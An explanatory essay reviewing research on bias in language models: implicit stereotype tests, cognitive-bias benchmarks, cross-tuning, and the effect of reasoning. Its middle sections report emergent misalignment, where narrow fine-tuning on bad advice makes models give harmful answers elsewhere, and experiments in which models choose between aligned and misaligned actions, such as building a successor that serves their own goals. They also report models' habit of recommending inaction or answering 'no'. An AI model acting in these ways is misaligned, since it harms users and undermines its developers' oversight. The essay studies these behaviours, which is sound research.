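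Bai and colleagues then tried an indirect method. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and told it to write one of the names after each word. A preprint of the work, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), defines the score as

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

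The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time, 0 if it shows no preference, and −1 if it always reverses it. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

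The experiment used over 33,000 prompts to test eight models for 21 stereotypes. On average the models showed bias on 19 of the stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) later used the same method on seven models. These models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

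The test's format makes it unclear whether a model's answers show bias. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, reproduces the prompt, which mixes words like "wedding" and "marriage" with words like "management". Given two names and two obvious groups of words, a model might treat the task as a sorting puzzle with only one natural solution. Someone who knew the stereotype but rejected it could sort the words the same way.

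Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. They had GPT-4 write profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. GPT-4 tended to give weddings to Julia and management to Ben. It was also more likely to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings, and the models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts. But the decisions are better evidence that the associations affect what models do, because the models may have treated the word pairings as a sorting puzzle, which is a poor explanation of hiring advice.

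Models can sometimes identify bias in their answers afterwards. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT took the word test and was then asked whether it could be wrong. It immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings. By the earlier test for an irrational association, this counts against the model, because it had information that should have reduced the weight of the name but did not use it until asked.

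### The same tests on reasoning models

Bai and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test with newer models, using the fifteen stereotypes that had produced consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times with reasoning switched off and 50 times with it on. OpenAI's models had no such switch, so Apsel and Jones compared GPT-4.1 with o3, a separate reasoning model. For Llama, they instead added an instruction to think step by step.

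| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias by about two thirds in the OpenAI and Claude models and made no significant difference in the other two. The Claude result is more informative than the OpenAI result because it compares the same model with and without reasoning.

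Apsel and Jones then tested associations unrelated to social groups. Some words are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside good or bad ones. People talk of causing damage and restoring peace, for example, so "cause" picks up a negative association and "restore" a positive one. The models rated such words as neutral when asked directly, yet tended to pair them with good or bad words in the association test. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model.

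If writing out steps had replaced association with rules, both kinds of bias should have fallen. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that reasoning gives a model a chance to apply values it learned in later training, which address racism and sexism but not the kinds of words a verb usually appears with. They could not confirm this because the companies do not publish enough about how they train their models. They also caution that a model may score well on this test and still be biased in other ways.

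Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, avoided the objection about sorting puzzles by using a version of the test with correct answers. A model saw a word, such as one about careers, and had to choose the pair of categories that included its topic. Half of the trials used stereotypical pairs (male with career, female with family), and the other half reversed them. Gender was irrelevant to the task, so any drop in accuracy with the reversed pairs reflected errors by the model.

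Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate with the reversed pairs in the career test, meaning it misclassified about 7 more words out of 80. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a second test, on science and the arts, Claude's difference was only 2 points. Each figure comes from a single run of 160 trials, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

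Another recent test, *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), hints at people's groups through typical characteristics instead of naming them. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, all eight models with publicly available weights showed more bias with these hints than with named groups. Three closed commercial models scored almost the same either way. Among the open models, greater size did not reduce bias. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, had the highest bias score, 0.39, while the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.23.

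All these models learned from large amounts of human text, but some show the associations strongly and others hardly at all, so skewed text alone does not determine how biased a finished model will be. Developers' work after pretraining probably explains much of the difference, though none of these studies isolated the cause.

### Bad advice about cars and misconduct elsewhere

A model can also associate one kind of behaviour with another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. (A *misaligned* model acts against the intentions of its developers and users, for instance by deceiving them or giving harmful advice.) In their best-known case, they fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws.

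OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect. For each of several subjects, such as car maintenance, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct advice, obviously wrong advice or subtly wrong advice. Only the models trained on wrong advice became misaligned well beyond that subject. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused this misalignment, so the effect does not depend on copying examples.

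Other models wrote most of these examples. When people wrote the training text, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. The effect may therefore be less common in ordinary training than the experiments suggest. But *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that also found it under realistic conditions.

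*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often emergent misalignment occurs in three versions of a model, fine-tuned for medicine, finance and sports. Each version answered 168 questions outside its subject eight times each, giving 1,344 answers per version. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. Most answers were still acceptable, but giving harmful answers to unrelated questions more than a quarter of the time is a large change in a model's behavior.

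The three versions also changed in similar ways. The researchers selected 50 pairs of answers from the medical version's output, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's preference between them. The preference moved towards the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs for the finance version and in 49 for the sports version. Selecting pairs from one version's output may exaggerate the result, but in a separate set, the preference shifted the same way for every version in nine of ten pairs.

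*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning produced more misalignment on some questions than on others, and that the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicted which questions these would be. This suggests that the bad examples draw on associations formed in pretraining, rather than creating the misconduct from nothing.

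### Stories about AI in the training data

Training text contains a lot about AI, including novels, films and research papers in which machines deceive people or refuse to be switched off. People may write about such machines disproportionately often, because a computer that does its job is less interesting to write about. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a model behave like the machines it describes, a possible effect they call "self-fulfilling misalignment".

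Researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text, with other documents. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

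Each model then answered questions that described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, a model had to design its successor and could make it pursue either the developers' goals or the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations.

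| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so neither 45% nor 51% shows a preference for misaligned actions. The documents about badly behaved AIs affected answers only on the topics they covered, while the documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect that extended to other topics.

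Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in helpfulness and safety, and a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Afterwards, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

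The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can influence how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. It gives weaker support to the popular idea that frightening stories about AI will make real systems behave in frightening ways. The models were far smaller than current ones, the questions offered only two choices, and training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points.

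### A model that imitates an author

One objection to calling any of this irrational is that the model may be reasoning well about the wrong question. Pretraining never asks what is true or right. It asks what comes next, and the answer depends on who is writing. A good predictor should therefore work out what kind of author it is dealing with:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | text, author)

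On one view, a model predicts text by taking a weighted sum over the possible kinds of author, so fine-tuning on bad car advice acts as evidence about the author. Suppose a model starts with 1% weight on a malicious adviser and 99% on a competent one, and the malicious adviser is 50 times as likely to write a given piece of bad advice. By Bayes' rule, one example raises the weight on the malicious adviser to about 34%, and a second independent example raises it to about 96%. Someone malicious about brakes is probably malicious about money and medicine too, so expecting bad advice on those subjects would be a sound inference, even though the evidence behind it is bad.

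The account explains why correct advice does no harm, and why a change of context can prevent the damage. Tice and colleagues cite work on "inoculation prompting", in which stating the context for a bad behaviour during training can stop it from spreading. Similarly, an actor who reads a villain's lines on request gives no evidence of being a villain. Tice and colleagues use the related term "alignment prior" for the range of behaviour, good and bad, that a model draws on when it plays a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

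But a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, and it need not follow Bayes' rule to do that. Models have sometimes done badly when researchers asked them directly what different people would write. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people what abstract art and inkblots brought to mind. Other participants predicted how members of certain groups would respond, such as Republicans and Democrats, or introverts and extroverts. Two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, did both tasks.

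To measure how much the groups differed, the researchers had a language model read the responses and guess which of two groups each respondent belonged to. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model's accuracy was 46% to 60% on people's own responses, so the groups hardly differed. It was 57% to 79% on people's predictions, which exaggerated the differences, and 71% to 99.9% on the models' predictions. The models had invented stereotypes that matched neither the real groups nor the small differences that people exaggerated.

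Because the guessers were also language models, they may have found other models' stereotypes unusually easy to recognise. Both models are also small and no longer current. Still, their predictions about the groups were poor inferences, even though their only task was to infer what other people would write.

Whether the inference is sound also depends on the task. A model helping a novelist should continue a villain's speech in character. But a driver who asks about her brakes wants to know how to make them safe. If the model instead answers as an imagined malicious author would, its prediction may be rational, but its advice is bad and puts her in as much danger as if it had reasoned badly.

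### What changing the data achieved

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices far more than removing text about AI did. This still worked when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% or so of pretraining. The model then chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after later training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by 2 to 4 percentage points.

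However, the documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers had more success by training on good examples afterwards. When training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. This is encouraging for developers who notice the problem, but acceptable answers to test questions don't guarantee that the association is gone.

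The results for stereotypes are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on their human participants' responses, which differed little between groups, but the models continued to produce differences that were not in the data. According to Stanford University's (2025) report on the study of age and gender, the researchers criticised companies for relying too heavily on simple filters.

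A developer could also balance the text by including every sentence about a surgeon twice, once with each pronoun. The split would become 50/50, and the stories would contain as many women as men. But a model trained on this text might also output that half of all surgeons are women, which would be false in the example. The developer wants a model that has learned the 80% figure and uses it only where it is relevant, and the balanced text does not teach that.

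Even perfectly balanced training text might not prevent bias. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models can form new biases from the results of their own decisions. For example, suppose a model assigns a job to someone from one of two equally capable groups, and the person does well. If the model keeps choosing from that group because of this success, it will never get evidence that the other group would have done just as well.

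## Human errors of judgement in language models, and where they come from

A stereotype about weddings and offices concerns particular groups and jobs, whereas ignoring the size of a sample can distort a judgement on any subject. To test language models for such general mistakes, researchers have mostly given them the problems that psychologists once gave people.

### Choices about money and judgements of probability

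In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen of these problems. Six problems concern preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. The other ten concern beliefs, and include the Linda problem, the two hospitals, and the engineers and lawyers. Each model answered every problem 100 times. The researchers called an answer rational if it fitted expected utility and Bayes' rule, and human-like if it made the mistake most people make. The models came out between 2022 and 2024, so they are well behind current ones.

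One of the preference problems comes from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. You have received $1,000, and you can either take another $500 for certain or accept a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a separate question, you have received $2,000, and you can either lose $500 for certain or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cares only about the final amount should make the same choice twice. Most people choose the safe option when the question is about winning and gamble when it is about losing. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the safe option both times in every run.

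Over the whole set, the largest models made human errors about preferences much more often than about beliefs.

| Model | Preference problems with mostly human-like answers (out of 6) | Belief problems with mostly rational answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models showed less of this contrast. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief problems, and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference problem, and the small Claude 3 Haiku to three. Bini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human ratings makes larger models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers about probability, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

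It is also less clear that the preferences are mistakes. All four models in the table were averse to ambiguity in every run of a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn if red wins a prize, and also if black does. No single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices, because if fewer than half of its balls are red, more than half are black. Yet some decision theorists consider it reasonable to avoid unknown odds. The scoring also treats caution as part of rationality. The researchers would have classed a model that gambled in both of the questions about $1,500 as neither rational nor human-like, even though its answers would have been consistent.

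In a further experiment, the models saw charts of randomly generated numbers and had to forecast the next ones. Each number *x* was a fixed fraction ρ of the one before it, plus a random shock:

*xₜ* = ρ*xₜ*₋₁ + shock

If ρ, the fraction of each number expected to carry over to the next, is 0.2 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast for the next one is 10. People tend to overestimate this persistence and might forecast 30, as if ρ were 0.6. The smaller language models made the same mistake. The larger ones were roughly right about the next number but overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling the larger models what kind of process had produced the numbers made their forecasts more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people.

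### Beliefs that interfere with logic

People often confuse whether a conclusion follows from its premises with whether it is true. Take the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. But if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk. Many people accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, because people's judgments depend on what the argument is about and not only on its form.

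*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews the research on content effects in language models. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) reported these effects in syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and in a card puzzle by Peter Wason. Typically, the puzzle's four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Asked to turn over only the cards that could break the rule, many people choose A and 4, but the correct choice is A and 7. People do much better if the rule concerns something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024) gave models a choice of conclusions and found that they favoured plausible ones, whether or not those followed from the premises. Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) found content effects in several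 other kinds of logical inference.

The effect was still enough of a problem in 2026 for SemEval, an annual competition for language-processing systems, to set a task on it. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, the organisers provided 960 syllogisms, with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments that were believable or unbelievable. They scored systems by a formula that penalises any influence of believability:

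score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system's score equals its accuracy if it has no content effect, and its accuracy divided by about 1.7 if its content effect is 1. The competition is evidence that researchers do not consider the problem solved, but it does not show how often the best commercial models still make the error.

A model can show a content effect and still have learned some logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who searched inside language models for the components that handle syllogisms. They found a mechanism that works for any content, as rule-based inference should, but it was entangled with the models' world knowledge. This resembles Sloman's account of human reasoning, in which rules can only partly suppress an association.

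Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable may be useful in ordinary life, where premises are rarely certain and an absurd conclusion is a good reason to suspect that one of them is false. It is a mistake only when the question is purely whether the conclusion follows from the premises. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) included nonsensical problems alongside those that agreed or conflicted with common sense, to test how well a model reasons when its beliefs can neither help nor mislead it.

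### Familiar questions and changed wording

Many textbooks and articles discuss the classic problems, so a model may recognise them. This could hide a bias, because the model may repeat the correct answer that textbooks give to the Linda problem. It could also produce a bias, because the same textbooks report the answer most people gave. Bini and colleagues used the psychologists' questions almost unchanged, so the large models' success with the belief problems may be partly due to memory. The forecasting experiment is better evidence of their ability, because no textbook contains its random numbers.

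In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models recognised published experiments. They converted 258 experiments on common-sense judgement, from 100 papers, into a standard format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They also showed models the materials from 175 studies and asked for the paper's title. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 titles exactly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named five. Neither model matched human answers significantly better on the studies whose titles it recalled more accurately. But a model could remember a finding without the title, and the Linda problem is much more famous than most of these experiments.

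Results can also depend on how researchers word a question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* examines the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. The paper concludes that earlier claims about how language models make such judgements "cannot be upheld" and recommends sounder methods for future studies.

If a bias appears across hundreds of new scenarios, it is unlikely to come from one awkward phrase or one memorable textbook example. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. They tested each bias in 200 scenarios, with five variations of each. In one scenario, the model is a quality manager in the semiconductor industry. The scenarios share a format, however, which could still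 affect a model's answers.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A model could pick up human errors from its pretraining text, or later from the answers that people write and rate during fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these sources in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, a method they call *cross-tuning*.

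Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data are public. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks with single answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times, with different random settings, which gave them twelve models. Models that share a fine-tuning dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, while the similarity should follow the pretrained model if they come from pretraining.

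The researchers measured 32 biases, most of them with the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Each test compares a neutral question with a version that adds something irrelevant. In the neutral version of the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what percentage to allocate for some purpose. In the other version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the shift between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is positive if the shift is in the direction of the human bias. Each model gets 32 scores, and the distance between two models' sets of scores measures how much their biases differ.

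| Comparison | Average distance if shared | Average distance if different |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models built on the same pretrained model were about 11% closer to each other in their biases than models that were not, while sharing fine-tuning data brought models only about 4% closer. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. The comparison gives this conclusion limited support, because 11% is a modest difference and all these models are small and old.

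The pretrained models also showed little bias before fine-tuning. On valid syllogisms, T5's content effect was −0.03 before its original fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards, whereas OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most of the T5 models still had positive scores, and most of the OLMo models negative ones. Pretraining therefore seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, but fine-tuning was needed to bring it out. To explain this, Itzhak and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias in the model, but they did not measure it.

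The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the network. OLMo and T5 have different designs and learned from different text, so either could explain why their biases differ. Pretraining the same network on several bodies of text would separate the two effects, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) link some biases to the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, they compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule.

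The models were more altruistic than the people, but they also had a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. Parents show this bias if they refuse a vaccine because of a small risk, even though the disease is more dangerous. In another study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", but the people did not. If one employee asks whether she should report a colleague and another asks whether he should keep quiet about one, a model that answers "no" to both gives opposite advice about the same decision.

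Chatbot training could plausibly cause both biases. Developers discourage models from endorsing harmful acts, and a model could generalise this into a habit of recommending inaction or simply saying "no". Part of what looks like an exaggerated human bias would then come from an attempt to make the model safe.

These findings are compatible with the results of cross-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues compared two fine-tuning datasets with each other, so their method would not detect a bias that both datasets cause to the same degree. They also left out reinforcement learning from human ratings, a common part of chatbot training. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists this as a separate source of cognitive bias because the raters are biased.

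### Invented currencies and papers about loss aversion

A model can also copy human behaviour from a prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this with two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the currencies were objectively equal, with an exchange rate of one to one, but that people treated them differently. In one condition, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. In the other, the names were reversed. They ran 100 separate sessions for each condition and model.

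The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. Both models accepted the certain payment more often if it was in the currency that people preferred. This pattern appeared in 37.5% of sessions when the certain payment was 10, which equalled the lottery's expected winnings, and in 17% when it was 5, which was half as much. The researchers accept that this is not necessarily irrational, because people might have had an unknown reason for their preference.

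In the next experiment, the reported choices contained almost no information about which currency people preferred. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would choose the larger amount. So would someone who valued each Tana slightly more, at 1.05 Tenits, because 11 Tanas would then be worth only 11.55 Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as they had when people really preferred them. GPT-4o's explanations show that it inferred a preference for Tenits in every session.

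The models' mistake is partly excusable, because the prompt presented these choices as examples of people treating the currencies differently. A cooperative reader might assume that the examples illustrated a real preference, much as some people read more into the Linda problem than it states. But the prompt also included the amounts, and a careful reader would have noticed that they explained every choice.

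Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested whether models copy a bias from papers that call it a bias. They gave each model the abstract of one of three papers, which put people's loss aversion, λ, at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and offered it a series of coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $10. Without any paper, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, so it would risk up to about $5.50 to win $6. After the abstract that reported 1.96, its λ rose to 1.79, and it would risk only about $3.35. After the abstract that reported 1.07, its λ was 1.04. The full text of the paper that reported 1.96 had a smaller effect, raising λ to 1.52. Qwen changed much less. Its λ was 1.17 after the 1.96 abstract and 1.05 after the 1.07 abstract.

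The researchers suggest that scientific papers about biases may become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. The experiment gives this idea limited support, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model given only a paper about how people gamble, and then asked to decide whether to gamble, could reasonably interpret the question as asking what people would do. The experiment also tested the effect of text in a prompt, not in the training data. GPT-4o's pretraining data very probably included a great deal about loss aversion, one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics, yet the model was barely loss-averse until the prompt included the abstract.

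Bini and colleagues found a similar effect with clearer instructions. They added a summary of human biases to three problems about gambles, and told the models to act as rational investors and avoid those biases. The share of rational answers fell by about 29%. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors, without the summary, raised it by only 3% to 4% across the whole set of problems. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. Describing the biased answers may also have made them more likely.

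Changing the format of the questions can make models copy people less. In an earlier experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih, the models became more or less loss-averse depending on how they were told people had behaved. When GPT-4o instead had to decide on all the gambles together, this information influenced it only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not lower its average payoff.

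### Errors that people do not make

Language models make some errors that do not seem to be copied from people. GPT-4, for example, has much more trouble counting 29 letters than 30, an error with no obvious human counterpart. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues traced errors of this kind to next-token prediction, which makes models sensitive to how common a piece of text is.

Bayes' rule can explain the error. Suppose that a model's rough internal count leaves 29 and 30 equally likely, and that "30" is four times as common in text. The model should then give 30 a probability of 80%. This is a sensible guess for a system that cannot count reliably, but anyone who can count the letters one by one can ignore how often "30" appears in text.

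The order of the options can also unduly influence a model's choice. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In 30% to 66% of comparisons between two items, the models' choice depended on which item came first. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance. Telling the models to ignore the order greatly reduced the bias on opinion questions, but similar warnings made errors of judgement such as anchoring slightly worse.

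People are also sensitive to order, for instance in surveys, but in models this sensitivity has an additional cause. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so they process the second option in light of the first but not the reverse. Song and colleagues cite evidence that this design makes models prone to order effects whatever the training data contain.

Even the best current models' judgements differ greatly from people's. Wu and colleagues measured how closely each model's average answers matched people's, using *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The best model scored 0.59 on text-only experiments and 0.43 on videos. For comparison, the average answers of two random halves of the human participants in the text-only experiments would match each other at about 0.93, after correcting for the halves' smaller size. Models also gave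 nearly the same answer each time they were asked the same question, whereas people's answers varied.

There is little sign that the low match is due to the models reasoning better than people. In the eleven experiments that reported people's accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among these experiments, Gemini resembled people more where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Most of the other experiments asked for judgements without a correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so a low match there means that the model differs from people, not that either is irrational.

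### Similar errors without copying

When a language model makes a human error, it may not have learned the error from humans. People and language models both have to generalise from limited examples and answer with limited computation, and these constraints can produce similar shortcuts. Nobody taught Tversky and Kahneman's flight instructors their false belief that praise makes trainees perform worse, and a model trained only on records of the same flights and feedback could form it too.

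Anchoring could arise in either way. A model may have read many conversations in which a number one person mentions shifts the other's estimate. But the numbers in a prompt are usually relevant to the question, so a model that had never read about a biased person could still learn to rely on them too much. A test of anchoring gives the same result in both cases, and so does cross-tuning, because a model would carry either habit from pretraining into fine-tuning.

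How to remove an error depends on its cause. If a model copies biased judgements from its training text, better text should help, just as training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices. If the error comes from a useful shortcut or from the order in which the network reads, the developer has to change the training task or the network, or give the model a better procedure.

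Even where a bias comes from the training text, it may be hard to correct. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that developers can balance a dataset to counter a social bias, but that cognitive biases pervade language and there is no obvious balance to aim for. The paper suggests judging each bias by how well it works in the world, since people's heuristics often succeed. By that standard, a developer might keep a model's bias against absurd conclusions but try to stop it from answering "no" to both versions of the same question.

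## Whether longer reasoning and formal checking remove the errors

A developer who cannot remove biased judgements from the training text might still correct the model's answers. The model could reason for longer before answering, or a separate program could check its answers and reject the wrong ones.

### Longer reasoning and the six biases

According to dual-process theory, slow deliberation overrides fast associations. If the steps that a reasoning model writes work like deliberation, the model should become less biased as it writes more of them.

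Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. In each scenario, the model makes a managerial decision by picking an option on a numbered scale, once in a neutral version and once with an irrelevant addition. Kraishan ran seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some ran without reasoning, and the others could write up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens before answering. Kraishan repeated every combination ten times, making 12,350 calls to the models in total.

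The bias score for a scenario is

*s* = *k* × (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / (*n* − 1)

Here *μ*₁ is the average option the model chose in the altered version, *μ*₀ is the average in the neutral version, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, and makes the score positive when the model's choices shift in the same direction as people's. If a scale has 11 options and mentioning a high number moves the average choice from 4 to 5.6, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. A score of zero means that the irrelevant feature made no difference.

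Reasoning did not reliably bring the scores closer to zero. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.03 higher with reasoning than without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 lower to 0.07 higher, so reasoning is unlikely to have reduced the bias by much on these scenarios. No model's bias fell reliably as the model wrote more.

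| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards an irrelevant number | +0.16 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing plan because they chose it | −0.07 |
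| Availability | Judge frequency by what comes to mind | −0.04 |

Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. It appeared in all seven models and was as strong with the longest reasoning as with none. The negative scores don't make the models more rational than people, because an irrelevant feature still changed their answers, though in the opposite direction. Loss aversion may be an exception. Kraishan suggests that someone who cared only about average winnings would show the same shift, in which case the score counts sensible choices against the models.

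The experiment used only five scenarios per bias, and only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. It is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because the models' responses were fairly short. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 regardless of the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model did not keep to the limits and averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600. All of these models were well behind their developers' best by the time the study appeared in October 2026.

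The failed prediction may also be evidence against the theory behind it, because deliberation, as De Neys argues, corrects people's intuitions less often than the theory implies. A model's written steps could therefore resemble human deliberation fairly well, including in the errors they leave uncorrected.

A simple instruction did slightly better than extra reasoning. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the average anchoring score fell in all five scenarios. The reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and may be due to chance.

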